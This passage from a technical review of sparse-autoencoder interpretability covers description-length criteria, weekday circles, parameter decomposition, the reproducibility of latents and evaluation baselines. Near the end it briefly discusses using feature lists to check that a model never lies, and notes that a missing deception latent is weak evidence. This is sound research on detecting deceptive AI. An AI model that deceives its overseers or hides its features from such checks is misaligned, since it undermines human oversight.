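so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1.41) reproduce the same activation with two active latents each. Neither contains a negative coefficient. If people have labelled the three latents "symbols", "numbers" and "inability", the explanation in words changes with the code. Reconstruction error and L0 give no reason to choose either, so a standard SAE does not define a unique explanation.

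Minimizing L1 would break this tie in favour of (1, 1, 0), but that adds a third criterion. Minimizing description length breaks it because unusual strengths take more bits to state. If latent 1 has strength 1 in 99 per cent of its active cases and strength 2 in the rest, stating "1" takes 0.01 bits and stating "2" takes 6.6. This solution is incomplete, because the encoder determines which strengths are usual. If the encoder consistently produced the second code, strength 2 would become common for latent 1 and would take few bits to state.

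### Strokes in handwritten digits

To try out the method, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They varied the width and L0 but kept only settings that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Most runs lasted more than 1,000 passes through the data.

They then rounded the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allowed. Rounding to about 5 bits per non-zero coefficient changed the error by roughly 0.0001, similar to the variation between settings. For each latent, they counted how often each rounded value occurred and computed the entropy, then added up the entropies.

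Narrow SAEs with many active latents gave long descriptions because each description included many activation strengths. Their latents resembled small fragments of digits. Very wide, sparse SAEs also gave long descriptions, because identifying the active latents took many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the training set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be reused across digits.

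Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and choosing by L0 alone would have selected the memorized digits. But the evidence that strokes are correct is that they look right to people. These SAEs also described the images themselves, so the experiment does not test whether MDL finds features inside a network. Ayonrinde and colleagues make "no guarantees" that an SAE's features are the true generating factors.

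### The coding scheme can decide the winner

In the earlier example of a parent and child at right angles, an L1 penalty favoured the merged pair. Assume that the parent is present 10 per cent of the time and the child in a quarter of those cases, both with fixed strengths. The true pair has one latent for the parent, on 10 per cent of the time, and one for the child, on 2.5 per cent of the time. The merged pair has one latent for the parent alone, on 7.5 per cent of the time, and one for the parent and child together, on 2.5 per cent of the time.

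If the sender codes each latent separately, the costs per activation are

$$H(0.1) + H(0.025) = 0.638 \quad\text{(true pair)},$$
$$H(0.075) + H(0.025) = 0.553 \quad\text{(merged pair)}.$$

MDL then chooses the merged pair, just as sparsity does. But the sender of the true pair wastes bits by reporting that the child is absent when the parent is absent too. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a tree-shaped code avoids this by mentioning the child only when the parent is on:

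$$H(0.1) + 0.1 \times H(0.25) = 0.550 .$$

The description of the true pair is now shorter by 0.003 bits, so the preference has reversed even though the network, the activations and both dictionaries are the same.

The merged pair can also use a better code. Its two latents are never on together, so the sender needs to report the second only when the first is off. That takes $H(0.075) + 0.925 \times H(0.027)$ bits, which is again 0.550. The two dictionaries tie exactly because both distinguish the same three states (neither feature, parent alone, both), which occur 90, 7.5 and 2.5 per cent of the time, and the entropy of that distribution is 0.550 bits. The bracket example has the same problem. Its dictionaries take 1.44 and 1.97 bits under separate coding, but the best code for either takes 1.36.

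Coding each latent separately therefore lengthens the description when the latents are statistically dependent. It adds 0.088 bits for the true pair and 0.003 bits for the merged pair, whose latents are nearly independent. This preference for independent latents is useful if the network's features are independent, but it counts against the correct answer if they form a hierarchy. The tree code removes that penalty, but using it requires already suspecting a hierarchy and knowing which latent is the parent.

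### Days of the week

So far, every unit has been a single direction. In some language models, however, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, reports using an SAE-based method to find circles for weekdays and months. He also reports that the circles affect the models' behaviour, and concludes that not all features are one-dimensional.

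A dictionary can represent the weekday circle with seven directions, one per day, or with a single two-dimensional unit. L0 is lower with seven directions, because only one is active at a time, while a point in the plane needs two coordinates. Description length depends on which points occur. If only seven equally common points occur, identifying one takes 2.8 bits, while two coordinates at 7 bits each take 14. Coding the seven latents separately would take 4.1 bits, because that code doesn't use the constraint that exactly one is active. If points between the days also carry information, such as the time of day, seven labels lose it and the two-dimensional unit is the better description.

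In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between the days mean anything. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. They moved an early-layer activation around the curve in equal increments and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so behaviour changed in seven steps.

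Earlier work had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Changes of the same size along a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

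Activations did not fill the gaps between days even when a prompt divided confidence between two of them. They stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the circle. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered. But the preceding text shifted all seven days together, and subtracting that common shift left seven separate clusters.

These results support seven discrete states arranged on a circle rather than a continuous variable. The states are regularly ordered and spaced, so the results do not show that they are unrelated directions. Weekdays are an easy case for finding discrete states because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces.

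Researchers also disagree about what the circle is evidence of. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the training text. How often two months occur near each other depends only on the interval between them, so January relates to March as June does to August. Let $g(i-j)$ be the resulting score for months $i$ and $j$, the same in both directions. Multiplying the table of scores by a wave that completes one cycle a year gives back the same wave, rescaled:

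$$\sum_{j} g(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \lambda \cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},$$

and the same holds for the sine with the same $\lambda$. Word-embedding models compress such a table by keeping its strongest patterns. If this pair is among them, month $j$ gets the coordinates $(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}, \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12})$, which lie on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues report that their predictions match large language models. The geometry persists even when they remove every sentence in which two months appear together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that also affects which other words appear near each month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

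This account explains why a circle appears but not whether the model computes with it. Engels reports causal evidence that it does. However, Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a Llama model represents cyclic concepts on a circle but calculates with them using ordinary base-10 addition. A two-dimensional unit could therefore correctly describe the activations without being used in a given calculation.

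### Describing the weights

One response is to look for short descriptions of the network's weights, since the weights carry out the computation. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights into parts that sum to the original weights, chosen so that only a few parts are needed to process each input.

The three directions at 120 degrees show the idea. A network that stores three input features along them multiplies the inputs by the matrix

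$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can split $W$ into *rank-one* matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes to another. Splitting it by rows gives two parts. When one feature is present, the network needs an average of 1.67 of them, since feature 1 uses only the top row and the other two features use both. Splitting $W$ by columns gives three parts, but the network needs only one of them when one feature is present, and the columns are the true feature directions.

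The same test works where the network reads the features back out. If only feature 1 is present, ReLU removes the interference at feature 2, as before, so removing some or all of the part that reads feature 2 doesn't change the output. That part therefore counts as unused.

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. It splits a network's parameters into parts, estimates how much each part contributes to the output, keeps the top few for each input, and trains them to reproduce the network's behaviour. APD found the planted mechanisms in toy models, including models of superposition. However, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD succeeded only within a narrow range of settings and required a good guess of how many parts each input uses. Each part also took as much memory as the whole network.

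Their stochastic method (SPD) uses rank-one parts and trains a second, small network to predict each part's importance $g$, between 0 and 1, for a given input. Training multiplies the part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r ,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with $g = 1$ always stays, while one with $g = 0$ may stay, shrink or vanish. The output must remain the same either way, and a penalty keeps importances low. SPD recovered the planted mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD could not handle in practice.

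These successes came with help that would not be available in a real network. A mechanism may consist of several rank-one parts, and in the toy models the experimenters already knew which parts belonged together. The toy model of superposition also receives its features as separate inputs, so the columns of its first matrix are already the components the method is meant to find. In a language model, most matrices receive activations in which the features already overlap.

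*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, in which the parts must reconstruct the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a 67-million-parameter language model. Their method, VPD, searches for harmful ways to remove the supposedly unused parts, because random removals can miss the worst cases. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. About 10,000 remained in use, and on average 205 mattered at each position in a text.

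The search for harmful removals is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaces one mechanism with three copies for different contexts, each able to produce the full output alone, and adds a fourth part that cancels the surplus. The parts still add up to the original weights, and using only the copy for the current context gives the correct output. But removing only the fourth part makes the output three times as large as it should be, so training penalizes the split.

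To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of available parts. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count includes parts that are active at least once per million tokens, whereas the figure of about 10,000 counts parts with an average importance above one in a million. In the same test, they trained transcoders, sparse stand-ins for some of the network's layers, and these used nearly all their available latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. A stable number of parts is good evidence against runaway splitting but, like agreement between SAEs, does not establish that the parts are right.

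VPD also has an explicit penalty based on description length. The rationale is that a part used more often must be stated more precisely, because each use adds to the total error. The penalty grows roughly as $n \log_2 n$ for a part used $n$ times. A part used 500 times adds about 4,480 to the penalty, while two parts used 250 times each add about 3,990 together. The penalty therefore favors splitting a part that performs unrelated computations, but some parts still seemed to perform two, depending on the sign of their input.

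The main failure is that a longer search finds combinations of supposedly unused parts whose removal ruins the model's predictions. The table gives the resulting KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original model's.

| Steps in the search for a harmful removal | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

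Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, many unused circuits each add a little interference, and most of it normally cancels. A thorough enough search could remove only the circuits whose interference is negative, so that the positive interference adds up. Nobody has a rule for how much robustness is enough, so the numbers in the table mix errors in the decomposition with interference that a correct decomposition might also show.

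Keeping only the parts with non-zero importance gives predictions about as good as those the original model made 11.8 per cent of the way through its training. VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in their usual way, but it had no clear lead when all the methods had the same training objective. Editing a single part by hand changed the model's predictions of emoticons in the intended way, which is some causal evidence.

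Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether these methods separate real connections from interference in a network where the amount of interference is known. They also cite doubts about the assumption that mechanisms simply add up in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their method shortens the description of the weights used on each input, while the goal is a short description of the computation. They know of no general way to measure how simple a computation is.

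### When the shortest description is true

Information theory does connect short descriptions to truth, but the connection concerns probabilities. If activations occur with probabilities $p$ and a sender designs a code for probabilities $q$, the average cost is

$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac1{q(x)} = H(p) + D(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the activations and $D$ is the KL divergence, which is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The true distribution, if it is among the candidates, therefore gives the shortest code on average. With enough data, the total reduction in code length exceeds any fixed number of bits needed to describe the model.

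However, a distribution does not determine a dictionary. With suitable codes, the true and merged pairs assign the same probabilities to the same three activations, so both reach 0.550 bits and more data cannot distinguish them. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as the conditions in the uniqueness theorems. The merged pair satisfies all the sparsity conditions, since it never uses more than one latent at a time, but the data lack variety because the child never occurs alone.

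If none of the candidates is the true description, MDL selects the one that needs the fewest extra bits. A sender who must code latents separately cannot use the child's dependence on the parent to save bits, so the merged pair gives a shorter description. Better data would only make its selection more certain. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that shorter models often predict new data better, but the merged pair would predict new activations perfectly well.

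Even when a true feature means a unit of the shortest description (the third sense in the background section), MDL has no defined answer until someone specifies the allowed codes, the precision of the numbers and the tolerated error.

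## Language models, where the answer is unknown

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true directions to check a dictionary against. Researchers instead compare a trained SAE with alternatives such as a second SAE trained from another random start, a larger SAE, an SAE with random parts, or directions computed from labelled examples. An incorrect SAE can pass these comparisons and a correct one can fail some of them, so the value of each result depends on which errors the comparison could have exposed.

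### Two runs on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in their random starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the two SAEs' latents one to one, with the highest possible average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each time with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

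The remaining latents, called orphans, included some meaningful ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict its activity well. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of words. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs were easier to explain.

Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a precondition for recovering any true dictionary. They are right if the dictionary is meant to be complete. But if a network had twice as many features as the SAE has latents, two runs could recover different halves of the features and both be correct.

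Further runs count against the simplest version of this defence. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs. If every latent had an independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in each other run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight other runs. The actual figure was 35 per cent, so some latents recur in almost every run and others in almost none. Wider SAEs also agreed less with each other, though they should agree more if they were covering more of one fixed list.

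Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because absorption gets worse as SAEs become sparser, while agreement improves. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

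### Unstable latents in a shared space

A latent from one SAE can fail to reappear in a second because the second SAE missed something or represented the same thing with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own.

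The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but this study used narrower SAEs and a different model, and did not require encoder directions to match. About 52 per cent of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were *unstable*, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable latents because they are active less often. Removing stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. Automatic explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions.

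Individual unstable latents did not reappear across SAEs, but together they occupied much the same space in each. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as its own. The unstable latents were also less spread out than the stable ones. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills evenly, was 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents.

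This concentration is modest, since 60 per cent of the layer is still about 460 dimensions. Part of the gap may come from there being fewer unstable latents (about 1,600) than stable ones (about 8,600), because a smaller set of random directions fills a space less evenly.

A test with planted features shows how such instability can arise. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions in a plane can reproduce the same points. In such a case the SAE finds the right plane, but its latents in that plane may not correspond to any of the features. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

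The type of SAE made a large difference on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

The ReLU SAE is the best of the four by this measure, but its runs may be converging on a wrong dictionary, because its L1 penalty favours the merged pair in the parent and child example.

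Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. So high reproducibility need not make reconstruction much worse, though this method requires training several SAEs first.

### Whether more data helps

Too little training data appears to explain only part of the disagreement between runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the amount from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at around 8 per cent.

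Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using three language models and four types of SAE. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference with 25 million tokens, and sparse probing accuracy was close even with 5 million. Absorption did not improve consistently with more data.

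The dictionaries changed much more. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. An SAE can therefore score about as well as the reference on standard tests while sharing few of its latents. It is hard to tell how far 29 per cent falls short, though, because two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens might not match completely either.

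Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries must converge to each other as data increases if two conditions hold. Training must approach the best solution to its objective, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. This uniqueness is the identifiability that the earlier theorems try to establish.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Researchers must also choose the number of latents, and that choice changes what they find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, ask whether any choice gives a *canonical* set of units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (indivisible).

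Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test completeness. It moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it *novel*. If adding it makes reconstruction worse, the combined SAE is representing the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace the similar latents already there. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity. On GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

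They used eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma-2-2B. They found novel latents at each increase in size from 768 to 12,288 latents. This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, because the added latents reduce a measurable error. It does not establish that some larger SAE would be complete.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an invented example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, even though colour and shape vary independently.

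Counting bits with a separate code for each latent does not prevent this either. If all nine combinations are equally common, the six latents take 5.5 bits per input and the nine take 4.5. As in the parent and child example, the best code is the same length for both dictionaries, here 3.2 bits.

Leask and colleagues trained *meta-SAEs* to look for such combinations in real SAEs. A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and decomposes each one into a sparse sum of more basic directions. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The basic directions tended to resemble latents in smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents, especially in large SAEs, are often not atomic.

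The decomposition is suggestive, but it does not establish how the network uses the Einstein direction. That direction could lie near the directions for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related, even if later computation uses it as a single unit. The geometry would look the same if later computation used the parts separately. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its directions may depend on its size and random initialization.

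### SAEs with random parts

Other tests check whether an SAE with restricted training scores as well as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues, who found good reconstruction but poor recovery in their planted test, also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, the decoder directions stay fixed at random values. In another, the encoder directions stay fixed, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In a less restrictive version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

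The four measures were explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. Sparse probing here uses only the best latent for each property. Causal editing tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

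The headline comparison is close. Frozen SAEs score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single frozen SAE achieved all three scores. The breakdown for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, shows where they come from:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
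|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with the frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing, where guessing scores 0.5. It does poorly on editing, where the softer version matches the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues sampled the frozen decoder's directions to match the overall spread of the real activations.

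The softer version is less random than it sounds, because a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In a layer of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so the decoder direction can reach a similarity of nearly 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the softer SAE has practically no chance of aligning *exactly* with an arbitrary feature, but the SAE may still have learned a good deal about that feature.

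Results under tighter constraints support this reading. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when the required similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.95, and it was 0.56 when the decoder was completely frozen at uniformly random directions.

The editing score averages how often an edit changes the chosen fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, so frozen SAEs match them there mainly because neither kind edits well.

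Across all settings, with three runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so it is too strong to say that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones. The results do support the narrower conclusion that an interpretability score of 0.90 is not strong evidence for a dictionary, since a heavily constrained one gets 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

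They also observed that, early in the training of one JumpReLU SAE, most decoder directions were still close to their random starts even though reconstruction had almost stopped improving. If many latents stay near where they began, different starts will give different dictionaries. But staying near the start cannot explain the stable latents on GPT-2. If two latents have unrelated starts and each keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its own, their similarity to each other can reach only about 0.36, far below the 0.7 that counts as a match, so the stable latents must have moved a long way to reach the same directions.

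### SAEs on untrained networks

An experimenter can also randomize the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained language models, whose weights were still random. The latents could still receive plausible automatic explanations.

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text it receives. A latent can therefore respond reliably to a certain word, and a description of that word will predict when the latent is active. An accurate description of the text that activates a latent is therefore not evidence of what the network learned in training.

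Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and added their measure of reproducibility. SAEs on the random network again got high interpretability scores, but very few of their latents reappeared across runs. On the trained network, a large group of latents remained stable over a wide range of matching thresholds. Reproducibility thus reveals a difference between the two networks that automatic explanations do not. This is some evidence that the stable latents depend on structure that the activations gained through training.

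It is weaker evidence about how the network computes. Training could arrange activations in a reproducible pattern because the pattern is common in text, as in the account of the month circle, even if later layers don't use each direction separately.

### Controlling false discoveries

A researcher who checks 30,000 latents against some property will find many that correlate with it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false positives among the variables it selects.

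The method creates an artificial partner, or knockoff, for every latent. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but carry no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives both sets and learns a weight for each member. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff, the latent's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

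An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents lie above $t$. The method selects the latents above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

where $q$ is the share of false positives the researcher will accept.

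Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation from a 32,768-latent SAE on Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 latents. If its assumptions hold, on average at most about 13 of these should be false positives.

Those assumptions are doubtful here. Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if the latents followed a joint Gaussian distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. A classifier might give a real latent more weight than its knockoff because their distributions have different shapes. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian assumption in the abstract but writes elsewhere that the guarantee does not require normality.

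Its conclusion that the other 75 per cent of latents are noise or spurious correlations does not follow either. A latent for French text or legal citations may be real but irrelevant to whether a film review is favourable. The method also cannot show whether Pythia-70M uses the 129 latents it selects. The probing results show that latents of an SAE with a random encoder can also predict labels, so knockoffs would probably select some of those too.

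### Causal effects and supervised features

Shi and colleagues arrange claims about a feature on a scale, from its presence in the activations at the bottom to an explanation of the network's computation at the top. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

The best defence of SAEs comes from experiments of this sort. In two earlier examples, removing the Arabic-script latent or the latent for the word "short" damaged the expected predictions. Such effects are hard to attribute to the text alone. But they don't show that the latent is one of the network's own features, because removing a mixture of two features also affects whatever depends on either.

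Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, add a standard of comparison. They chose a task that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced which parts of the network do this and what information they represent: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the two first appear.

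Because these attributes were known, Makelov and colleagues could compute directions for them from labelled examples. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding one such direction per attribute to the overall average gives a reconstruction of any activation in the task. The resulting dictionary shows how well a good dictionary can perform.

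They then ran the same tests on SAEs. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the model should still prefer "Mary" to "John". If they remove the reconstruction and leave only the average and the SAE's error, the preference should disappear. Changing a few latents should change one attribute, such as the name, without changing the others. Edits using some SAEs trained on sentences from this task, including TopK SAEs, were about as effective as edits using the supervised directions. SAEs trained on general web text also contained interpretable latents for the task.

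This is better evidence than a high interpretability score, because it concerns what the model does and sets a demanding standard. But its scope is limited, because the most successful SAEs were trained only on sentences built from a template, in which little varies apart from the names and their order. People also chose the attributes used to define the supervised directions, and other attributes might describe the same activations. Makelov and colleagues designed the test so that an SAE can pass with directions that differ from the true ones, as long as they are similarly useful.

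### Useful and true

Results on practical tasks have been mixed. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues in which other methods often outperformed SAEs. According to the title of Wu's work, "even simple baselines" beat SAEs at steering language models. Smith's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. However, Shi and colleagues find that SAEs and related methods support useful detection and intervention in particular settings.

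A dictionary of true features can still perform worse than a simpler method. Labelled examples of sentiment let a probe learn to combine every direction in the layer that carries relevant information. Sentiment may be spread over many latents, as Enkhbayar's 129 suggest, and an SAE restricted to a few of them will do worse than the probe even if each one is a genuine feature.

Success on a task is evidence that a dictionary's latents are true features only to the extent that wrong latents would have failed. In probing and automatic explanation, frozen SAEs often score close to trained ones even though their latents are quite wrong. Editing at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is a better test, since an SAE with a fully frozen decoder does badly there.

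Many uses of SAEs do not require true features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations. Someone who wants to detect a known topic can measure whether a latent detects it without knowing whether the network has a matching unit.

Other uses depend on the answer. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and use the list to verify that it will never lie. That requires a complete list, because the absence of a latent for deception is reassuring only if the SAE would have found one had the model contained that feature. A third of the latents in one run appear in none of eight other runs, so a latent's absence from a single dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

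## Separately trained networks that learn the same features

A feature found in two separately trained networks seems better supported than one found by two SAEs trained on the same network, because networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to produce the same artefact by accident. How much a match adds depends on how often artefacts recur. Suppose, with invented figures, that real features reappear in a second network 80 per cent of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 16 if artefacts are accidents of one training run and reappear 5 per cent of the time, but by only 1.14 if artefacts have a common cause and reappear 70 per cent of the time.

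Separately trained networks often learn from much the same data and tend to have similar architectures, and either could lead them to learn the same features. Two networks trained on similar data can both pick up a regularity that neither uses as a separate unit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists common representations among the phenomena that have appeared across models as the field settled on best practices, so some of the agreement may come from shared engineering.

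Researchers also tend to apply the same decomposition method to both networks, and the method alone can produce agreement. Suppose two networks each contain a parent feature, present on 10 per cent of inputs, and a child feature, present on a quarter of those inputs. If an SAE merges the pair in each network, both dictionaries contain a latent that is active only when the parent occurs without the child. On the same inputs, these two latents have a correlation of 1 with each other but only 0.85 with the true parent.

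### Four image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four classified about 59 per cent of the test images correctly. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the unit in the same layer of another network with the most strongly correlated activity.

Some units had almost perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first layer, 17 per cent of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

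Two networks can store the same features along different directions, so a poor match between their units does not imply that their features differ. Suppose one network stores two independent, equally variable features in separate units, while another rotates them by 45 degrees. Each unit in the second network then mixes both features and has a correlation of only 0.71 with either unit in the first. If each unit mixes four such features equally, the correlation drops to 0.5.

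Li and colleagues allowed for such mixing by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with an L1 penalty on the weights. Reasonable predictions took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that small groups of units span subspaces common to both networks, even though the individual directions differ. For example, one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five.

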